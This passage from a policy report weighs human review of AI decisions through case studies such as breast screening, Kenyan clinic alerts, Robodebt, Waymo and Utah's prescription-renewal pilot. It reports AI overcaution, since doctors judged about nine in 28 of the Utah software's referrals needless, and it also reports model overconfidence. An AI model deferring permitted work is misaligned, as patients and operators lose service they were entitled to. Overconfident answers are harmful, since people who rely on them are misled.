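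### When the AI's confidence is a poor guide

Selective automation works only if the AI's confidence indicates which answers are likely to be wrong, and many models are bad at this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how sure they were of each answer. Models were graded by Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who picked one of the four options at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The two best scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Some questions were unanswerable by design, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, so the test is probably harsher than office work.

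Models are more overconfident on longer tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting, and overestimated it by 13 to 41 percentage points. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on an unusual task, guessing which answer a seventeen-year-old had written. For five of them, confidence was not a useful guide to which guesses were right. For three of those five, less confident guesses were more likely to be right, so the paper notes that sending those guesses to people would have meant reviewing the wrong ones.

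An organisation can correct simple overconfidence if it has enough past cases with known answers. If the software was right on only 80% of the cases it rated 95% likely to be correct, the organisation can treat a 95% rating as 80%. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o's scores similarly. But software that is right 90% of the time and rates every answer at 90% is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings are still useless for deciding which cases to send to a person.

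The correction can also become inaccurate over time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes earlier research finding that raw confidence can become unreliable when the questions change. An agency therefore has to keep checking a random sample of the cases the software decides alone. Otherwise it will learn the right answer only for the cases it sent to people, and it will have no way to notice if answers the software gives with 95% confidence are now right only 85% of the time.

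Small errors in confidence matter most when the cut-off is strict. In the example of the perfect reviewer, the cut-off is 99.5%, so software should act alone only if its chance of error is at most 0.5%. If its confidence is three percentage points too high, it will act alone on cases with a 3.5% chance of error, seven times the limit.

Letting a language model decide when to ask for help adds another problem, because the model may apply a cut-off that nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask for help when that accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, and let it reason for longer, it made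 the right choice in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%. None of the eight models is among the strongest today, but the result is a good reason for an organisation to set the cut-off itself and test whether the system follows it.

Even a well-calibrated system will sometimes be confident and wrong, and under selective automation no person reviews those cases. At a confidence cut-off of 96%, the system would wrongly decide as many as one in 25 of the claims closest to the cut-off. Some claimants would lose money as a result, and they would need to be able to appeal to a person.

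### Sending part of a decision to a person

An agency can have a person judge only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, ask which parts of a decision a person should judge when the AI has already given an opinion on all of them.

One example is peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where reviewers give each paper an overall score. The researchers split the reviewers' work into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. AI models scored every paper on all ten. A statistical model then predicted the reviewers' average score from the AI's scores plus human judgments on a few aspects.

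Under the simplest version of their theory, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

*β*² × *v*

Here *v* is how much human judgments of that aspect vary in ways that the AI's scores can't predict, and *β* is how strongly the final score depends on that unpredicted part. A constant bias in the AI doesn't increase *v*. If software always rated claimants' pain one grade too low, the agency could add a grade. But if it gave every claimant the same rating, the agency would need an examiner to tell them apart.

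On 3,408 papers from 2019 and 2021, GPT-5-mini's scores combined with human judgments on three aspects predicted the average score about as well as human judgments on all ten aspects. The prediction missed by 0.475 points on a ten-point scale with the combination, 0.481 with human judgments on all ten, and about 0.70 with GPT-5-mini's scores alone. When asked directly for a verdict, GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected.

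The three aspects were the same for every paper: evidence, originality and significance. Choosing aspects by importance alone worked badly, often worse than choosing at random, because the AI could already predict some of the important ones. Choosing the aspects on which the AI and the reviewers seemed likely to disagree most also did worse.

The test was retrospective, which limits what it can show. The team used an AI model to extract "human judgments" from old reviews, rather than having reviewers judge only three aspects. Those reviewers had assessed the whole paper and given the same scores that the model was predicting. Tan and colleagues say the results are probably optimistic. When they used one reviewer's text to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still provided roughly 90% of the improvement that all ten did. They make no claim about hours saved, since a reviewer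 has to read the paper however many questions they answer.

The formula can also miss a rare problem, even when it is the most important thing about a case. It never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the old reviews discussed it, which left almost no variation to learn from. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge aspects like ethics, whatever the formula's result. They also recommend that some randomly chosen cases get a full human review and that a person make the final decision.

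### The task or the case

The sign-off rule and Bara's matrix both choose one arrangement for a whole type of task. In the fact-checking experiment, the best single arrangement was to automate everything, which achieved 73.3%. Dividing the statements by the AI's confidence achieved 74.9%, even though they all belonged to the same task and would have had the same rating for structure and verifiability. So when the AI's confidence is informative, it is better to choose who decides case by case.

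Before an agency can choose case by case between software and a person, it needs to know how much harm each kind of error does and whether the law or fairness requires a person to decide. It also needs past cases with known answers to check whether the software's confidence matches how often it is right. Sometimes it should first divide the task, as Tan's team did, and have people judge the same part in every case.

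For the earnings check in the warehouse worker's claim, the agency can compare the software's confidence with what payroll records later show. It could let the software pass her when her pay is clearly below the threshold, and send her file to an examiner when the records conflict or when the answer would end her claim. No record can settle her residual functional capacity, so the agency could never check the software's confidence in those assessments and should leave all of them to examiners.

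## Reviewed systems that worked and unreviewed systems that failed

Past deployments support the sign-off rule less than their outcomes suggest. Some medical AI has done well under a clinician's control, and some automated benefit systems have wrongly charged or accused people whose cases nobody had checked. The evidence is unusually detailed, because researchers have tested the medical systems on real patients in large trials, and inquiries and courts have examined the benefit systems. Human review explains part of the medical results, but some of the failed systems had reviewers too, and the best documented failure, Australia's Robodebt, was a highly structured calculation.

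### Breast screening in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over much of the second reader's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how software called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score. On scans scored 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the scan without them. Only a radiologist could decide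 to recall a woman for more tests. The AI therefore replaced the second reader for most women, but a radiologist still read every scan.

An interim analysis covered 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Radiologists per scan | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

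The software failed to score the other 306 scans, which went to ordinary double reading. Radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the slightly larger control group. Lång and colleagues estimate that, at 50 scans an hour, this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

The trial mainly tested whether screening with less human reading would miss more cancers. It measured this by interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than the old one, a margin set in advance.

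*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed. However, the 12% reduction announced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) could easily be due to chance.

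Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (sensitivity), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups (specificity).

The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. By ecancer's counts, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, while 82 and 93 more appeared later as interval cancers. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by 11. Some of the rest may have been caught more than two years early, which is good for the patient, but others may never have caused harm. In the interim analysis, the AI group had more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue (60 against 38), and Lång and colleagues acknowledge that this raises a concern about overdiagnosis.

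The structure of the task and human review both seem to have helped. Mammograms have a standard format, the reader chooses between recalling a woman and clearing her, and biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many mistakes. This gave the developers good training data and the researchers a reliable way to measure the results.

Human review mattered for the scans that the AI scored as highest risk. Radiologists were told to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. They recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 women to the 861 recalled in the whole AI group. The interim analysis could not yet show how many of the 301 had a cancer that the radiologists missed.

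For scans scored 1 to 7, the case for a human reader is much weaker. Radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 women, or about one per 100 hours of reading at 50 scans an hour. A health service might still think that worthwhile. But the trial had no group in which AI cleared scans alone, so its results can't be used to measure how much the remaining radiologist added. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals, since AI-supported screening still requires at least one radiologist, but that requirement was part of the trial's design and was not tested.

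Most researchers try to prevent automation bias, but in this trial Lång and colleagues wanted the AI to sway the radiologists. They expected that knowing the AI's score would make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so they saw no sign of harm. They warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much once they believe it is safe. All but one of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, so a clinic with less experienced staff might not get the same results.

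### AI as the reviewer in Kenya

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, a person makes each decision and AI checks it, the reverse of the usual roles. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As a clinical officer fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to the model GPT-4o. The tool then shows a green light (no concerns), a yellow light (a comment the clinician may open) or a red light (a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before continuing). The clinician can then change the plan or keep it.

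One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her detect an infant's heart defect, which she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits after Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Outside physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those who had it.

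The tool had much less effect when clinicians used it without support. In the first month, they left red alerts unresolved in about as many visits as colleagues for whom the software ran silently. They made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then assigned coaches, highlighted good examples and showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group.

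Two deaths during the study show why it matters whether anyone acts on a warning. One patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult issued several red alerts, but the clinician may never have seen them because the pop-ups were still unreliable. The other patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool. The silent version also raised red alerts in that case, but the clinician could not see them.

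The lower error rates may partly reflect better paperwork, because the raters saw only the written records and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. When two physicians rated the same visit, they showed only fair agreement on whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and had employees among its authors.

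In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to higher-level care or a missed diagnosis. The failure rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated effect of AI was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

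Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians was more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. These ratings suggest that clinicians often under-responded to the alerts, although the panel had time to think that clinicians lacked with a patient in the room.

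The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason the better advice did not clearly lead to better health. It can't be the only reason, since patients in the earlier study reported no clear benefit even with the coaching. Also, most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so there are few treatment failures to prevent.

Penda's experience with AI Consult supports an arrangement in which a person decides, the AI flags possible mistakes, and someone makes sure the flags get read. The benefit did not come from a person catching the AI's mistakes. Structure also explains little of it, because the work ranged across primary care and much of the evidence was free text. The model cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents that the clinics appeared to save on antibiotics.

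### Robodebt's structured calculation

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. It ended in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful, according to the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that by then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports, and it agreed to an A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

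A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme. The overview of its findings, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the software produced a debt:

1. It compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had declared to the benefits agency.
2. If the two differed, the agency told the person to go online and explain.
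3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which could be the whole tax year.
4. Wherever the average was higher than the person could earn on full benefit, the software recorded an overpayment and raised a debt, to which the agency could add a 10% penalty.

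Suppose that a student earns $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work and claims a benefit from January to June. She truthfully declares no income for those months. Her employer reports $13,000 for the tax year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights at $500 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 a fortnight, the software concludes that the agency overpaid her by $100 in each of 13 fortnights. She now owes $1,300, or $1,430 with the penalty, although she was entitled to every payment. (The figures are invented, but students were especially exposed to this error, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.)

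This is among the most structured kinds of office work. The inputs are numbers from official records, the procedure is division and subtraction, and anyone with a calculator can check the result. Someone using Bara's ratings could have given it High for both structure and verifiability.

Robodebt was also not AI in the usual sense. The Commission described a system of fixed business rules that was "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The software had faults, such as counting some earnings twice when employers' names did not match, but fixing them all would not have stopped it from charging the student $1,300.

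The deeper fault was legal, because Australia's Social Security Act bases a person's benefit on what they actually earn each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. An annual average does not show fortnightly earnings. The social services department's lawyers had raised this concern in 2014, and a document sent to ministers in February 2015 stated that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal prepared for Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging, stated that no legislation was required, and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

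The scheme also made people disprove the debt. Previously, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, got detailed pay records from the employer before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, going back up to five years, although the agency's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had closed. Letters went to old addresses, and staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off them to make people respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the agency could have expected its software to apply averaging to most of the others by default.

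In Robodebt's main online phase, nobody at the agency could stop a wrong debt before the notice went out. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts or notifying people of them, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

### Two benefit systems where people did take part

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, which looked for fraud by comparing claimants' statements with employers' records. It too ran on fixed rules and sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period, in its case a three-month quarter. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer in time, the agency could make a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, and the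 state took money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later rechecked its fraud findings. Of about 40,000 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in about 22,000 others, and 44% of those were wrong. Involving staff may have prevented many errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Either way, a 44% error rate is far too high for accusations of fraud.

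MiDAS fits the sign-off rule better than Robodebt does. Finding a mismatch between two records is structured work, but deciding whether a claimant lied or misread a form takes judgment about intent. MiDAS treated the mismatch as proof that the claimant had lied.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a machine-learning model to select applications with a high risk of mistakes or fraud. For a time, the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials examined the selected applications by hand, but the system did not show them why it had selected each one.

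Much of the harm came later, from people applying rules. For years the authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small errors, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of their own contribution. The country's highest administrative court upheld this strict reading of the law until 2019. Officials also stopped payments to about 300 families, mainly because the families used a childminding agency under investigation, and they didn't need a model to single these families out. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had debts they could not pay, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

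The Dutch case hardly belongs among the unreviewed systems, because it had human reviewers for individual files and judges above them. But the reviewers didn't know why files had been selected, which they needed to know to question the selection, and the judges endorsed the rule that did the most damage.

### Klarna brings people back

The best-known reversal by a company is less clear-cut. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, about issues such as refunds and returns. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. It claimed that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that the average time to resolve an issue had fallen from 11 minutes to under two.

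No employee approved the answers from Klarna's AI assistant before customers saw them, although customers could ask for a person. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting customer service workers again so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna did not withdraw the assistant, which went on handling most chats, so the case is weak evidence that unreviewed AI fails at customer service. It better supports the conclusion that a company can misjudge how many customers have unusual problems. Klarna never published a comparison of wrong answers from the assistant and from its human agents. Unlike Robodebt's victims, most Klarna customers could complain and get a quick correction, so the company could discover and reverse its mistake within about a year.

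### Whether a reviewer would have prevented the failures

Klarna's aim of answering routine questions cheaply was reasonable. Having an employee approve every answer would have removed most of the speed and savings, and might have added little on a simple question about a refund. The customers whom the assistant failed needed a way to reach someone who could solve their problem, and Klarna's remedy was to staff human support better.

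In Michigan, reviewers could have prevented many false accusations by asking claimants what had happened, but they would have approved most of them if they had only confirmed that two records disagreed. In the Netherlands, officials who knew why the model had flagged a family might have challenged the selection. But better review would not have changed the harshest part of the policy, under which officials were expected to demand the full year's benefit back even when they found only a minor error.

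Robodebt comes close to testing whether human review prevents this kind of failure. Before the online system, the agency ran a pilot and a manual version of the scheme in which staff did the work, according to the overview in the Tasmanian Times. When a recipient did not respond, staff relied on the same tax data to raise a debt, so the unlawful method was in use even with humans in the loop. If staff had signed off on each debt in the online system, they would have confirmed that the software had divided $13,000 by 26 correctly, but not that the method was lawful.

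The older review process would have prevented most of the false debts, because officers looked for the actual fortnightly income. But they had handled only about 20,000 files a year, and the government planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at that pace. The predicted savings depended on skipping the step that established whether anyone owed anything, so proposing to add proper review would in effect have meant proposing to cancel the scheme.

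Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had more authority than a case reviewer, and they rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme still continued until a court ruled on the method. A reviewer who can correct only one case at a time may decide every case correctly without changing how the system treats the next person.

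The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, took the basic message of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) to be that "There should have been a human in the loop." The report's formal recommendations on automation are broader. The Commission called for a clear way to have decisions reviewed, plain explanations of how the automation works, and publication of its rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. None of these recommendations requires a named person to sign each decision. They cover the rule as well as the individual case, and a reviewer of Robodebt's debts would have needed to examine the rule.

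The Commission also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its investigation in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Their cases concerned how officials had handled the scheme, not who had approved a particular debt.

The agency could have discovered the problem cheaply before it sent a single letter, by running the averaging software on a few hundred closed files in which officers had obtained real pay records. But this needed someone who was willing to compare the results with people's legal entitlements and had the power to stop the launch.

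## Unreviewed systems that work and reviewed systems that failed

Driverless taxis and an automated eye test work without anyone checking each case, and lawyers and consultants have put their names to sources that AI invented. Such examples are easy to find, but they should be rare if the sign-off rule is right. The rule implies that AI will rarely do well where nobody reviews its individual decisions, and will rarely do serious harm on structured work that a named person has approved.

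### Driverless cars on city streets

Alphabet's Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff can give a car guidance about a confusing scene, but the software does the driving. Nobody could approve each turn of the wheel in time, so the realistic alternative to the software is a human driver.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, and estimates 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its rate was 82% lower, which means about 180 injury crashes over that distance where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Its rate of serious-injury crashes was 95% lower.

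These are Waymo's own figures, and the human crash rate they rely on is partly an estimate. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day. The human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating a sober, attentive driver would be harder, and Waymo says it can't yet estimate a local crash rate for such drivers.

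In an outside check, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, though on a small sample. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

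IIHS is much less happy with the monitoring. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate those competitors' crash rates. David Harkey, the institute's president, doesn't think the present system is good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### The same cars on freeways

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where its cars had a series of incidents in November 2026. On 5 November, three of them drove into an active closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless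 cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, but kept its city service running.

The company had already paused freeway rides in May. It told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and resumed the rides later in the year. The department concluded that the earlier fixes had not worked. Before it lifts the ban, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

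Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 incident, so a count of injury crashes would have missed the problem. The regulator acted on near misses. It could also take all the cars off the freeways with a single order, which nobody can do to a class of bad human drivers. But the cars share their faults, so several can make a mistake that one human driver might make, as when three of them entered the same closure in this incident.

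A car that can't handle a situation on a city street can usually slow down and pull over. Stopping on a freeway is more dangerous, and no fallback helps if the software doesn't detect the need for one. The cars' software evidently didn't identify the closure as a reason to stay out.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices. Regular screening catches this in time for treatment, but many patients never go. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, as the first AI system that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes. The software then recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in twelve months, or rejects the photographs as too poor to use.

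Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Among 819 patients with usable results, it caught 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of those without, above the preset minimums of 85% and 82.5%. It missed about one in eight patients with more than mild disease, but the harm from a miss is limited because the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should be back in a year. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist.

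An eye specialist with good equipment might well do better than the AI test, but for many patients the alternative is no examination. Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran the randomised ACCESS trial with 164 young people who had diabetes. Everyone offered the AI test had their eyes examined within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. Most of the benefit came from doing the test on the spot. Requiring a reviewer to approve each result might have reduced that benefit if patients had to wait for the reviewer.

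The fallback was less reliable than it sounds, because only 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal result went on to see a specialist. The software also checks for only one disease, so a clear result doesn't rule out glaucoma.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, argues that whoever makes an autonomous AI should be liable for its mistakes, and the company carries malpractice insurance. Responsibility is clearer under this arrangement than in many reviewed systems. The clinic's doctor, who may not be able to read a retinal photograph, doesn't have to sign off on the system's result.

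### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctors still review AI recommendations in Utah's prescription renewal programme, despite its reputation as AI that prescribes alone. Since January 2026, software from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. It checks the medication, asks about side effects and allergies, looks for drug interactions, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. In the current phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The programme was still in that phase seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s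 AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

This makes Utah a test of how to move from sign-off to looser review. Phase One covers the first 250 patients and Phase Two the next 1,000. According to Healthesystems, doctors would review every decision afterwards in Phase Two and a random sample in Phase Three. But Fierce Healthcare says the company would check 10% of cases in Phase Two. The difference matters because 10% is half the sample Bara would start with, and Bara's matrix doesn't allow sampling where errors affect safety.

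In the state's published results for the first five months, the AI recommended renewing 72 of every 100 requests and passed the other 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information on the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors considered about nine of the 28 referrals overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that, for a new system, "overcaution is appropriate and welcome".

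I would be unfair to call these bad results, but they measure agreement and not patients' health.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask. The 97% figure also rests on a lenient standard, since it counts a renewal as sound if either doctor approved it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, offers a better sign. It reports that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other.

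Small numbers are also a problem, because serious errors in renewals are probably rare. If 250 patients went through without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. After 1,250 patients without one, the limit would fall to about 0.24%. Both figures assume that somebody notices every serious error, which is less likely once doctors check only a sample.

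About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no reported serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that deliberate misuse could exploit, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, saying that a doctor reviews every renewal. That was a fair answer in April, but it will no longer hold once Phase Two begins.

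A commentary in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a check-up. Agreement rates do not measure the loss of those visits. The commentary also criticised Doctronic's terms of service for disclaiming liability. The state's slides list later changes to the terms "to clarify liability", but this does not necessarily mean that Doctronic has accepted liability.

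### Proofs that a program can check

A stricter check can sometimes replace human review of software. In formal verification, someone states precisely what a program must never do, and a person or another program writes a proof that the program can't do it. A proof checker, itself a fairly small program, then rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

Writing these proofs used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that its model Claude, in a project with a partner named Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first found and fixed bugs.

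This is an extreme case of Wei's asymmetry, because finding a proof can be very hard while checking it is mechanical. The checker is as reliable on the two-hundredth proof as on the first, and a fluent explanation doesn't affect its result. Nobody needs to trust Claude, and a human signature on each proof would add almost nothing.

People still have to check exactly what was proved. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, so someone who heard only that the library was "proved secure" could be badly misled.

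### What the working cases have in common

The successes share several features, though few of the cases have all of them.

| Case | Bounded domain | Outcomes someone can count | Safe fallback | Monitoring of the whole system | Liable operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo on city streets | Chosen cities | Injury crashes per mile | Pull over | Crash reports, with mileage volunteered | Waymo |
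| Waymo on freeways | Yes, but roadworks keep changing it | No published human comparison | Weak | Regulator stopped it after repeated incursions | Waymo |
| Eye screening | One disease | Results against expert readings | Specialist visit, if the patient goes | Hard, since misses may surface a year later | The developer |
| Utah, once sampling starts | About 190 drugs, renewals only | Agreement so far, not health | Doctor takes over | Monthly reports and an outside evaluation | Unclear |
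| Machine-checked proofs | The stated property | The proof passes or fails | Reject the proof | Every proof checked, but people must check the statement | Usually nobody |

The last entry reflects open-source licences, which normally disclaim any warranty. Liability matters most where the people who could get hurt can't check for themselves. Its absence seems to matter less for users of open-source software, who can run the checker, than it would for Utah's patients.

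The list doesn't guarantee success, because it was drawn from systems that had already succeeded, and a failed system can share some of the same features. Robodebt had a narrow domain and an operator that eventually paid for its errors. The most obvious missing feature was a safe fallback. When a welfare recipient didn't reply, the software raised a debt, whereas the eye-screening system sends a patient with unreadable photographs to someone who can examine her. An agency thinking of dropping case-by-case review could start by checking what its software does when information is missing or unreadable.

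### Lawyers who signed for cases that don't exist

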